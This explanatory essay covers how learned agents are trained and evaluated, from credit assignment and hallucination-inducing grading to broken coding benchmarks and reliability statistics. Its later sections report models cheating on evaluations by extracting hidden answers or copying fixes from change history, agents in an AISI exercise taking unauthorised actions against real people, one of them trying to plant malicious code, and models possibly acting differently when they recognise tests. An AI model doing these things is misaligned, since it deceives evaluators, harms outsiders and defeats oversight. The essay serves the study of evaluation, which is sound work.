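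In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. The first hides a reward of 1 but opens only with a code the agent must find by trial and error. Of the other three, one hides a reward of 2 and two hide a penalty of 2, and their positions change each time. A teacher who knows the positions always opens the door with the reward of 2. A student who copies the teacher but can't see the positions picks one of these three doors at random and averages ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 2 = −⅔, whereas learning the code would earn it 1 each time. Switching to ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards may not help, because the student would have to unlearn its habit and then find the code.

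The remedy, called ADVISOR, is to imitate the teacher only where the student can. A helper network sees what the student sees and learns only by imitation. When it can reproduce the teacher's choice, the student's training relies mostly on imitation. When it can't, the training relies mostly on rewards. The weight on imitation is:

w = e^(−αd)

Here d measures how far the helper's choice probabilities are from the teacher's, and α is a number the designer sets. If the miners can telephone the robot to say where they are, the helper can match the teacher exactly, so d is 0 and w is 1. Without a telephone, the helper gives the teacher's choice a probability of ½. With the measure Weihs and colleagues use, d is then the natural logarithm of 2, and w is (½)^α. If α is 5, imitation gets a weight of about 3%.

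With the doors, methods based on ADVISOR averaged 1, compared with −0.59 for imitation, 0 for reinforcement learning and −0.17 for the usual combinations of the two. In a more realistic navigation task, ADVISOR reached the goal 88% of the time, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. But when agents had to find a named object in a simulated home, ADVISOR succeeded 29.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for reinforcement learning alone.

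A similar gap may affect language models. If developers train a model on answers containing facts it doesn't know, it could learn to make factual claims whether or not it knows them to be true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which training on new information at first reduced false statements and later increased them. The result fits this explanation but doesn't show that imitation was the only cause.

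A student with this problem acts at random where it lacks information, when it should hedge or try to find out more. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, the goal is at one end of a corridor and the student can see only a short distance. It wanders left and right until an end comes into view. A sensible agent would walk straight to one end and turn back if the goal wasn't there.

### Separating an action's effect from chance

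Designers can use hidden information more safely by giving it to the part of the training system that evaluates actions and withholding it from the part that chooses them. This helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out how much an action contributed to a later result.

A common training method computes a signal by subtracting the expected result, called the baseline, from the actual result. A positive signal makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the robot still chooses each of its three options a third of the time. Its baseline in the first mine is (5 + 5 + 9) ÷ 3 = 6.33. Blocking neither shaft produces a signal of 9 − 6.33 = +2.67. Blocking A produces +3.67 if the miners are there and −6.33 if they aren't, an average of −1.33. The robot will therefore learn to block neither, although each lucky guess temporarily makes it more likely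 to block a shaft.

Now suppose that half of all floods trap ten miners and half trap a hundred, and that the robot finds out which only afterwards. Blocking neither shaft always saves 90% of them, and blocking a shaft still saves all or none. The baseline is now 34.83, the average over both kinds of flood. These are the signals when the robot blocks neither:

| Miners trapped | Miners saved | Signal with one baseline for all floods | Signal with a separate baseline for each number |
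|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | −25.83 | +2.67 |
| 100 | 90 | +55.17 | +26.67 |
| Average | 49.5 | +14.67 | +14.67 |

When only ten miners are trapped, a single baseline discourages the robot from making the best choice. Separate baselines leave the average signal unchanged but give each signal the correct sign, so the robot should learn faster.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to learn such baselines from what happens after an action. It gives the example of Alice, who is new to football and plays badly, but whose team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. If Alice expected an even match, her baseline is 0 and the win reinforces all her mistakes. If teams with Megan win 90% of the time, the baseline should be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which reduces the signal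 from the win to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

The extra information must be independent of the action, given what the agent knew when it acted. Megan's skill meets this condition because Alice's play didn't affect it. The number of survivors in the mine depends on what the robot did, so it can't be used. If the baseline included it, the baseline would always equal the result, so the signal would be zero and the robot would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues call this a form of "learned helplessness".

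To prevent it, they train one network to extract information that predicts the result, and another to guess the agent's action from that information. They penalise the first network if the information improves the second network's guesses. They prove that if the independence condition holds, the average training signal stays correct and the difference between the result and the baseline varies no more than before.

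In one test, an agent can pick up a key, then collects ten apples, then earns 1 for opening a door if it has the key. Each apple is worth 1 in some episodes and 10 in others, and this variation hides the effect of the key. An ordinary method needed about three billion steps to learn to open the door 80% of the time, while the new method learned the task quickly. But in a simpler problem with very little noise, the new method did worse than the ordinary one because its extra information still revealed something about the action.

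*Skill or Luck?* (2024) splits an agent's total reward into a part caused by its actions and a part outside its control. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests agents on a choice between two branches of a 100-step task. The first branch gives a reward of 1 at the end if the agent's final action is correct. The second has a 50% chance of giving a reward of about 1 near the start, whatever the agent does. Methods that couldn't connect the first choice to a reward so much later settled on the second branch, where the reward depends on luck. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the rewards, the ranking of methods reversed and their own method performed best.

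An agent with poor credit assignment may therefore prefer a quick gamble to a reliable reward that comes later, or keep habits that didn't contribute to its successes. But better credit assignment doesn't remove every kind of luck. A baseline that accounted for the miners' location would still give a lucky guess a signal of +3.67, because blocking that shaft was the best action in that flood. The robot can learn that guessing is a bad policy only from floods where it guesses wrong.

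### Grading answers as right or wrong

A language model that isn't sure of an answer can guess or say that it doesn't know. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then scores p on average, so the model should always guess, however unlikely it is to be right.

Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason why language models still hallucinate, or make confident and plausible false statements. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They also found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

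Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One outputs "I don't know" for the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, producing three correct answers and 27 false statements, and ranks higher with a score of 73.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

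p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above 0 if p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is higher than the threshold.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score at p = 0.8 | Average score at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 | 0.5 |

The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a threshold of 0.9, the model that guesses would score 73 − 27 × 9 = −170, while the other would still score 70.

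The foreman's tip had the same 90% threshold, because following it gains one miner or loses nine compared with blocking neither shaft.

One objection is that three categories are too crude. A wrong birthday and a wrong dose of medicine would receive the same penalty, and a biography can be mostly right. A model can also hedge, for example by saying that someone was born "sometime in autumn". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They think the penalty would ideally reflect an error's likely harm, but that this is impractical for a general test.

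A bigger difficulty is that the model needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that models systematically overestimate this. A model that is 95% confident but right only 80% of the time would answer at a threshold of 0.9 and lose an average of one point per question. The penalty gives developers a reason to improve the model's confidence estimates, but not a method for doing so. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. This seems right in principle, but it helps only to the extent that a model can detect its own uncertainty.

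Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the argument in *Nature* in May 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Other researchers have meanwhile built similar penalties into training. The usual training reward has the same flaw as the benchmarks. For example, *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the standard reward as 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.

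The simplest change is to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error, so that answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty trains a model for only one threshold. With λ = 9 the threshold is 90%, so the model should abstain at 80% confidence even if a user would want a guess.

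*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this by having the model state its confidence and averaging the reward over all thresholds. If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

y − (c − y)²

Suppose an answer is 80% likely to be right. If the model states a confidence of 0.8, its expected reward is 0.8 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.64. If it claims to be certain, the expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. So the model does best by stating its confidence accurately, and each user can ignore answers whose stated confidence is below a threshold that suits them.

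*CalibraRL* (2026) uses a related reward for models that answer from retrieved documents. The reward starts at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and subtracts a multiple of the same squared error. If the multiple is 1, a wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −1.81, and one given with 20% confidence scores −1.04. The reward for abstaining depends on how often the model's other attempts at the question are right.

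In theory, all these rewards favour honest uncertainty, but a model could still be poorly calibrated on questions unlike those in its training. The company could check by asking the model questions it can't answer. A model trained to guess will give precise answers that change from one attempt to the next, even when told that it may decline.

### Rewarding right answers reached by bad reasoning

A reward can also go wrong by ignoring how the model reached its answer. Suppose the robot writes down its reasoning before it acts. In one flood, it writes that the miners must be in shaft A because A comes first in the alphabet, and they happen to be there. An outcome-based reward depends only on the result, so the robot gets the full reward. A process-based reward also scores the reasoning steps, so it could penalise the inference from the alphabet.

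The two kinds of reward also differ when good reasoning leads to a bad outcome. If the robot follows a reliable foreman's tip that turns out to be false, an outcome-based reward gives it 0 for what feasibilists would call a competent failure. A process-based reward can still give it credit for choosing well.

Researchers were studying rewards for individual steps before the current methods became common. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) cites Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) as examples. It also says that rewarding individual steps works well in fields with clear logic, such as mathematics, but is hard to extend to open-ended questions.

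Developers have since achieved strong results without scoring the steps. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-R1 rewarded it for correct final answers and for using the required format, but not for its reasoning. The model still learned to check its work and reflect on its approach.

If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 95% of the time and careless reasoning 30% of the time, sound reasoning earns a higher average reward even though nobody checks the reasoning. The gap is narrower on yes-or-no questions, where careless reasoning may be right half the time. If a shortcut works on every training question, sound reasoning has no advantage over it.

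*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) tests whether this kind of training improves reasoning. The researchers gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. The trained models did better than the originals at every number of attempts. The improvement began early in training and extended to new questions. These results are good evidence that rewarding answers can improve reasoning, although the researchers acknowledge that checking the reasoning by hand is hard at scale.

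*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches a less optimistic conclusion, but about different questions: whether someone else could check the model's reasoning, and whether the model's answer depends on it. A model might write out a correct proof but get its answer some other way, or it might rely on its written reasoning but leave out the important steps. Both papers could be right, because training on final answers can lead a model to write correct reasoning more often without ensuring that it uses that reasoning.

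We could test whether the robot's written reasoning affects its choice by editing that reasoning. Suppose the robot writes, "The foreman says A, and foremen are usually right, so I should block A." If we change both mentions of A to B and the robot still blocks A, its written reasoning probably didn't determine its choice. *JudgeRLVR* describes another possible sign of training on final answers, which is that many models start to try one approach after another and revise their steps as they go. This makes the reasoning longer, though trying several approaches is often a good way to solve a problem.

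Training a model by rewarding its answers may mostly activate abilities it already has, according to evidence cited in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025). If so, this training won't help much with a kind of sound reasoning that the model never tries.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee* suggests two remedies. One is to train the model on a small set of high-quality examples of reasoning before rewarding its answers. This made the reasoning easier to check and more important to the answer, and both qualities kept improving during the later training. The other is to add both qualities to the reward, which improved them without reducing accuracy and didn't require examples from experts.

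The combined reward seems the better choice if the mine company has no expert examples. The company shouldn't reward the reasoning alone, because the robot could then learn to write convincing reports while blocking the wrong shaft.

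## Judge a learned agent from its test runs

Suppose the mine company tests 100 robots on three simulated floods each, and every robot guesses which shaft to block. On average, 100 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5 of them will guess correctly three times and save all 30 miners. A robot that always blocks neither shaft will save 27. If the company adds that robot to the test and buys the robot with the highest score, it will almost certainly buy one that guesses.

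Ten floods would be a much better test, because a guesser would beat the cautious robot only by guessing correctly ten times in a row, a chance of 1 in 1,024. But more floods won't help if the test is faulty, or if the robot passes by a method that won't work in a real mine. The company should therefore check the test before it counts any results.

### Check that the agent can pass from what it is told

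Suppose the company passes only robots that sound the siren twice after a rescue, but never tells them to. A robot that does everything it is asked will fail unless it happens to sound the siren twice.

A popular test of coding ability had this kind of fault. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a description of a problem in one of 12 public software projects and the project's code from before the fix. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works without breaking anything else. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and published 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified.

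OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of how the code was written. For example, one test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned.
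- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The first two groups have unstated requirements. They make up 54.3% of the audited problems, or about 75.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so we can't assume that 59.4% of all 500 are faulty. But 82 of the 138 are faulty, so at least 16% of the full set is faulty even if the other 362 problems are fine.

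If nothing a model has read reveals a requirement, the model can meet it only by luck. Suppose there are ten equally sensible names for a function and the hidden test accepts one. A model that writes otherwise correct code will pass one time in ten. But a model may have seen the answer during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the task description didn't ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced it. A model that remembers the answer can pass reliably, but passing this way is poor evidence that it could fix a new bug.

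OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher classed 200 of these as broken, and software engineers classed 249 as broken. They found four main faults:

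| Fault | What goes wrong | Is a requirement unstated? |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct solutions fail because of how they are written | Yes |
| Underspecified prompts | Solutions fail for lacking something the prompt left out | Yes |
| Misleading prompts | Following the instructions can lead to failure | Not necessarily, since the prompt may contradict the test |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete solutions pass | No |

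In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions called for one space, but the hidden test required two.

The best reported pass rate was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so that model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Low-coverage tests were the main fault in 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the passes were on tasks with some other main fault. The same calculation with the AI agents' count gives at least 26. OpenAI doesn't make this calculation, and the result doesn't show how the model passed. The model may have guessed, known the answer already, or noticed a convention in the code that the reviewers missed.

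That last possibility matters because an evaluator can reasonably test for things a competent engineer would infer. The evaluator can ask several people who haven't seen the hidden tests to solve the task from the same materials as the agent. If their solutions work but fail the hidden tests, the pass condition is probably unfair. The evaluator should also submit a deliberately incomplete solution, which ought to fail. These checks show that it is possible to pass for the right reasons, but they don't show whether a particular agent passed for those reasons.

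### Vary details that shouldn't matter

A robot might follow the foreman's tip when the message reads "The miners are in A" but ignore it when the message reads "Shaft A is where the miners are". If the company tested only the first wording, it would not know that the robot's choice depended on how the tip was phrased.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine language models for this kind of inconsistency. They wrote three scripted scenarios in which the model acts as an agent and has to make a yes-or-no choice:

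- It detects a chemical leak and must decide whether to intervene without its managers' permission.
- It must decide whether to recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer.
- It must decide whether to answer a bank customer's question about data policy directly or provide only a link.

The researchers considered both choices defensible in each basic scenario, so they measured how consistently the models chose. They worded each scenario in five ways, keeping the morally relevant facts and numbers the same, and combined each wording with five levels of stakes. They ran each of these 25 combinations 100 times, for 2,500 runs. In another 1,000 runs, they added facts that settled the dilemma one way or the other. Each model completed 3,500 runs per scenario, or 10,500 in total.

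At one level of stakes, a change of wording shifted the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the measured action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a shift of more than 50 points in at least one scenario, and the ninth had a shift of 46. With 100 runs per wording, the standard error of each rate is at most 5 points, so chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. An evaluator who ran one wording 100 times would get a precise estimate for that wording but could still be badly wrong about the others.

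The models did respond to some relevant factors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% of the time at the highest. In most cases, raising the stakes either moved a model's choices in one direction or didn't change them.

Libert and colleagues also scored how decisive each model was. If p is the proportion of runs in which a model takes the action, its score at one level of stakes is:

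1 − 4p(1 − p)

A model that takes the action half the time scores 0, and one that takes it 90% of the time scores 0.64. In the data-policy scenario, six of the nine models averaged less than 0.20.

This isn't obviously a fault. If a robot has to block one of two equally likely shafts, choosing at random is no worse than always choosing A, and the researchers thought both answers to the customer were defensible. They object that an indecisive model is unpredictable and treats identical cases in opposite ways. That is a good reason for a company to prefer a decisive model, but it doesn't show that either answer was bad. A model whose answer depends on the wording is harder to defend.

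A model that reliably makes the same choice can also fail to change it when the facts change. In the same scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently gave customers a direct answer, and it sometimes still did so after the legal team said the internal documents contained errors and the customer asked for the link. When the added facts settled what it should do, it chose correctly only about 72% of the time.

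Good results in one scenario didn't predict good results in another. On a combined score from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for data policy. The researchers acknowledge that three scripted scenarios are too few to rank the models, but the results do show that testing a model on one scenario in one wording can mislead us.

The evaluator should also test the agent with the settings that the company will use, because settings can change how often an agent breaks the rules. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. In a separate insider-trading scenario, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6.

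These results also make it harder to say what disposition an agent has. Libert and colleagues suggest that a model may have an underlying policy that the wording disturbs, or it may have no policy beyond its responses to particular wordings. A feasibilist could still score the agent over many wordings, giving more weight to the most common ones. But an agent that behaves consistently across five wordings might behave differently with a sixth.

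### Repeat the runs

Suppose a robot has a 70% chance of succeeding on each try, regardless of earlier results. The chance that it succeeds at least once in eight tries, which researchers call pass@8, is 1 − 0.3⁸, or about 99.99%. The chance that it succeeds all eight times, called pass^8, is 0.7⁸, or about 6%.

| Chance of success each time | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
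|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 99.99% | 6% |
| 90% | Over 99.99% | 43% |
| 99% | Over 99.99% | 92% |

The first measure is useful if someone can check several attempts and keep the best one, as a programmer often can. It is a bad measure for a rescue robot, since nobody can repeat a failed rescue.

It takes many runs to estimate the second measure accurately. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses a common formula, which divides the number of ways to pick k successful runs by the number of ways to pick any k runs. If an agent succeeds 8 times in 10, there is one way to pick eight successful runs and 45 ways to pick any eight, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1 ÷ 45, or 2.2%. The paper treats this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The formula gives the right answer on average over many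 sets of ten runs, but a single set can only give an estimate of 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%.

Ordinary success rates are uncertain too. If a robot succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true success rate is about 11% to 60%. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to about 22% to 40%.

Even a perfect test record leaves some doubt about the failure rate. A robot that fails 3% of the time has a roughly 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 runs without a failure. So after 100 runs with no failures, we can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. At that rate, the robot would fail in about 30 of its next 1,000 floods. We would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%.

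**Easy and hard tasks.** These calculations assume that every run has the same chance of success, but an average success rate can combine tasks that an agent always completes with tasks it never completes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that Agent S3, using GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten tries on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on about 36%. So it failed every try on about 22% of tasks and had mixed results on the remaining 42% or so. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the 78% figure would imply a 14% chance of success on each try, and the agent would almost never have succeeded ten times in a row.

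If a robot succeeds in every flood with a clear radio signal and fails in every flood without one, the company can avoid the failures by sending it only where the signal is clear. It can't do this if the failures are random. To tell which kind of failure it is dealing with, the company should test the robot several times in the same flood as well as in different floods.

**Setting the reliability bar.** Evaluators also have to decide how often an agent must succeed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. Both horizons measure task difficulty, not how long the model works.

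METR's prediction has the form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In a March 2026 analysis, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and a β of about 0.6. For a task that takes an expert eight hours, the formula gives the model about a 56% chance of success, which meets a 50% standard but is well below an 80% one.

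Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed eight hours at 50% reliability by April 2026, when the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* began. But the median expert in that survey gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours at 80% reliability by 2030. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, expected it by 2028.

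A rescue robot would need a much higher success rate than 80%. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, but this figure is probably meaningless. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring 99% horizons would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Even the 50% horizon depends on the choice of curve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Its 80% horizon rose to over two hours. The altered record was strictly better, but an evaluator who looked only at the 50% horizon would have concluded that it was worse.

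### Find out how the agent succeeded

Suppose the simulator stores the miners' location in a file, and the robot learns to read that file before every flood. It then always saves all ten miners. The method works every time in the simulator, so the robot's success there isn't a fluke, but the robot can't use it in a real mine, which has no such file.

METR (2026) had to deal with this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The model's 50% time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those runs:

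| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The scores diverge because they treat cheating differently. Suppose a model honestly passes three long tasks, honestly fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we leave out those four tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

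METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is the right choice if we want to know how often the model does the task as instructed. But this may underestimate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Leaving those runs out may also bias the result, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. In this case, it also removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. Counting cheating as success would make sense only if we wanted to know whether the model could get a passing result by any means.

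METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also suspects that the prompts and the wording of the instructions affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

Coding tests have had similar problems. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's change history. According to The Decoder, replacing the test raised the score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. The replacement test may have differed in other ways, so copying might not explain the whole change.

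According to Hyrax (2026), Cursor, a coding software company, audited Opus 4.8 Max's successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of them the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. This second-hand report doesn't show that the model couldn't have solved those tasks without help. Programmers have good reasons to look through a project's history, but here the history contains the answer only because the test uses a bug that someone has already fixed. The evaluator can remove the later history and run the same tasks again.

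To find cheating, evaluators have to look at what the agent did as well as its score. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and then several people review them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests comparing which actions an agent takes, and in what order, when it repeats a task. A sudden change in the agent's actions may mean it has found a shortcut, though many tasks have more than one legitimate solution.

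None of these methods can show that an agent never cheats. The evaluators may miss some shortcuts, and an agent that behaves honestly in a test without shortcuts might still use one it finds later.

### Count harmful attempts that failed

The opposite mistake is to ignore bad conduct because it happened to do no damage. If a robot tries to open a floodgate onto a village and the gate is stuck, the company should record the attempt even though nobody was hurt. Ignoring it would be like judging a drunk driver only by whether they got home safely.

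The *Incident Report* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026 describes a real case in which the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused to accept it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

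If AISI had counted only harmful outcomes, its record would have been 0 in 122. Counting runs with unauthorised actions gives 10 in 122, or about 8%. The second figure is more informative about the agents because they didn't control the maintainer's decision, and another maintainer might have been tired or less careful. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

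Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are rough guides at best because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used things that earlier ones had left behind.

The test conditions also make it hard to predict what the agents would do elsewhere. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and it hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge seem to the agent unsolvable within its intended scope. This is another reason to check the pass condition first. But the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions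 they needed.

For each attempt, an evaluator should record what the agent tried to do, what stopped it and how easily it could have succeeded. If reviewers would catch nine in ten attempts of a certain kind, we should expect one in ten to get through. The evaluator also has to look for attempts that caused no visible damage. AISI discovered the incident because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and it is now checking past tests for similar behaviour.

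### Ask whether the agent recognised the test

AISI couldn't be certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed the scenario was fictional. This affects how we should judge them, because an agent that knowingly targets a real person seems worse than one that thinks the person is part of an exercise. But an agent that makes this mistake is still dangerous, and the company shouldn't release it, just as it shouldn't release a robot that mistakes a real flood for a simulation.

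An agent could also behave *better* when it recognises a test. Suppose the robot blocks neither shaft in simulated floods but guesses in real ones. It could go through 3,000 simulated floods without a failure, but the low failure rate we calculated from them would apply only to simulations, however many we ran.

Making the simulations more realistic could help, and so could comparing test results with records from real use. If the robot can't tell a simulated flood from a real one, it can't follow one policy in simulations and another in real floods. But it is hard to be sure that it can't tell, because it might respond to a detail the designers haven't noticed, such as the regular timing of the simulated floods.

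METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This doesn't prove that the model would have behaved differently elsewhere. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's cheating was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious misconduct. METR might worry more if a later model showed much less bad behaviour, since that model could have learned to avoid detection instead of learning to behave well. METR thinks outside evaluators can't settle this with ordinary pre-release tests, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
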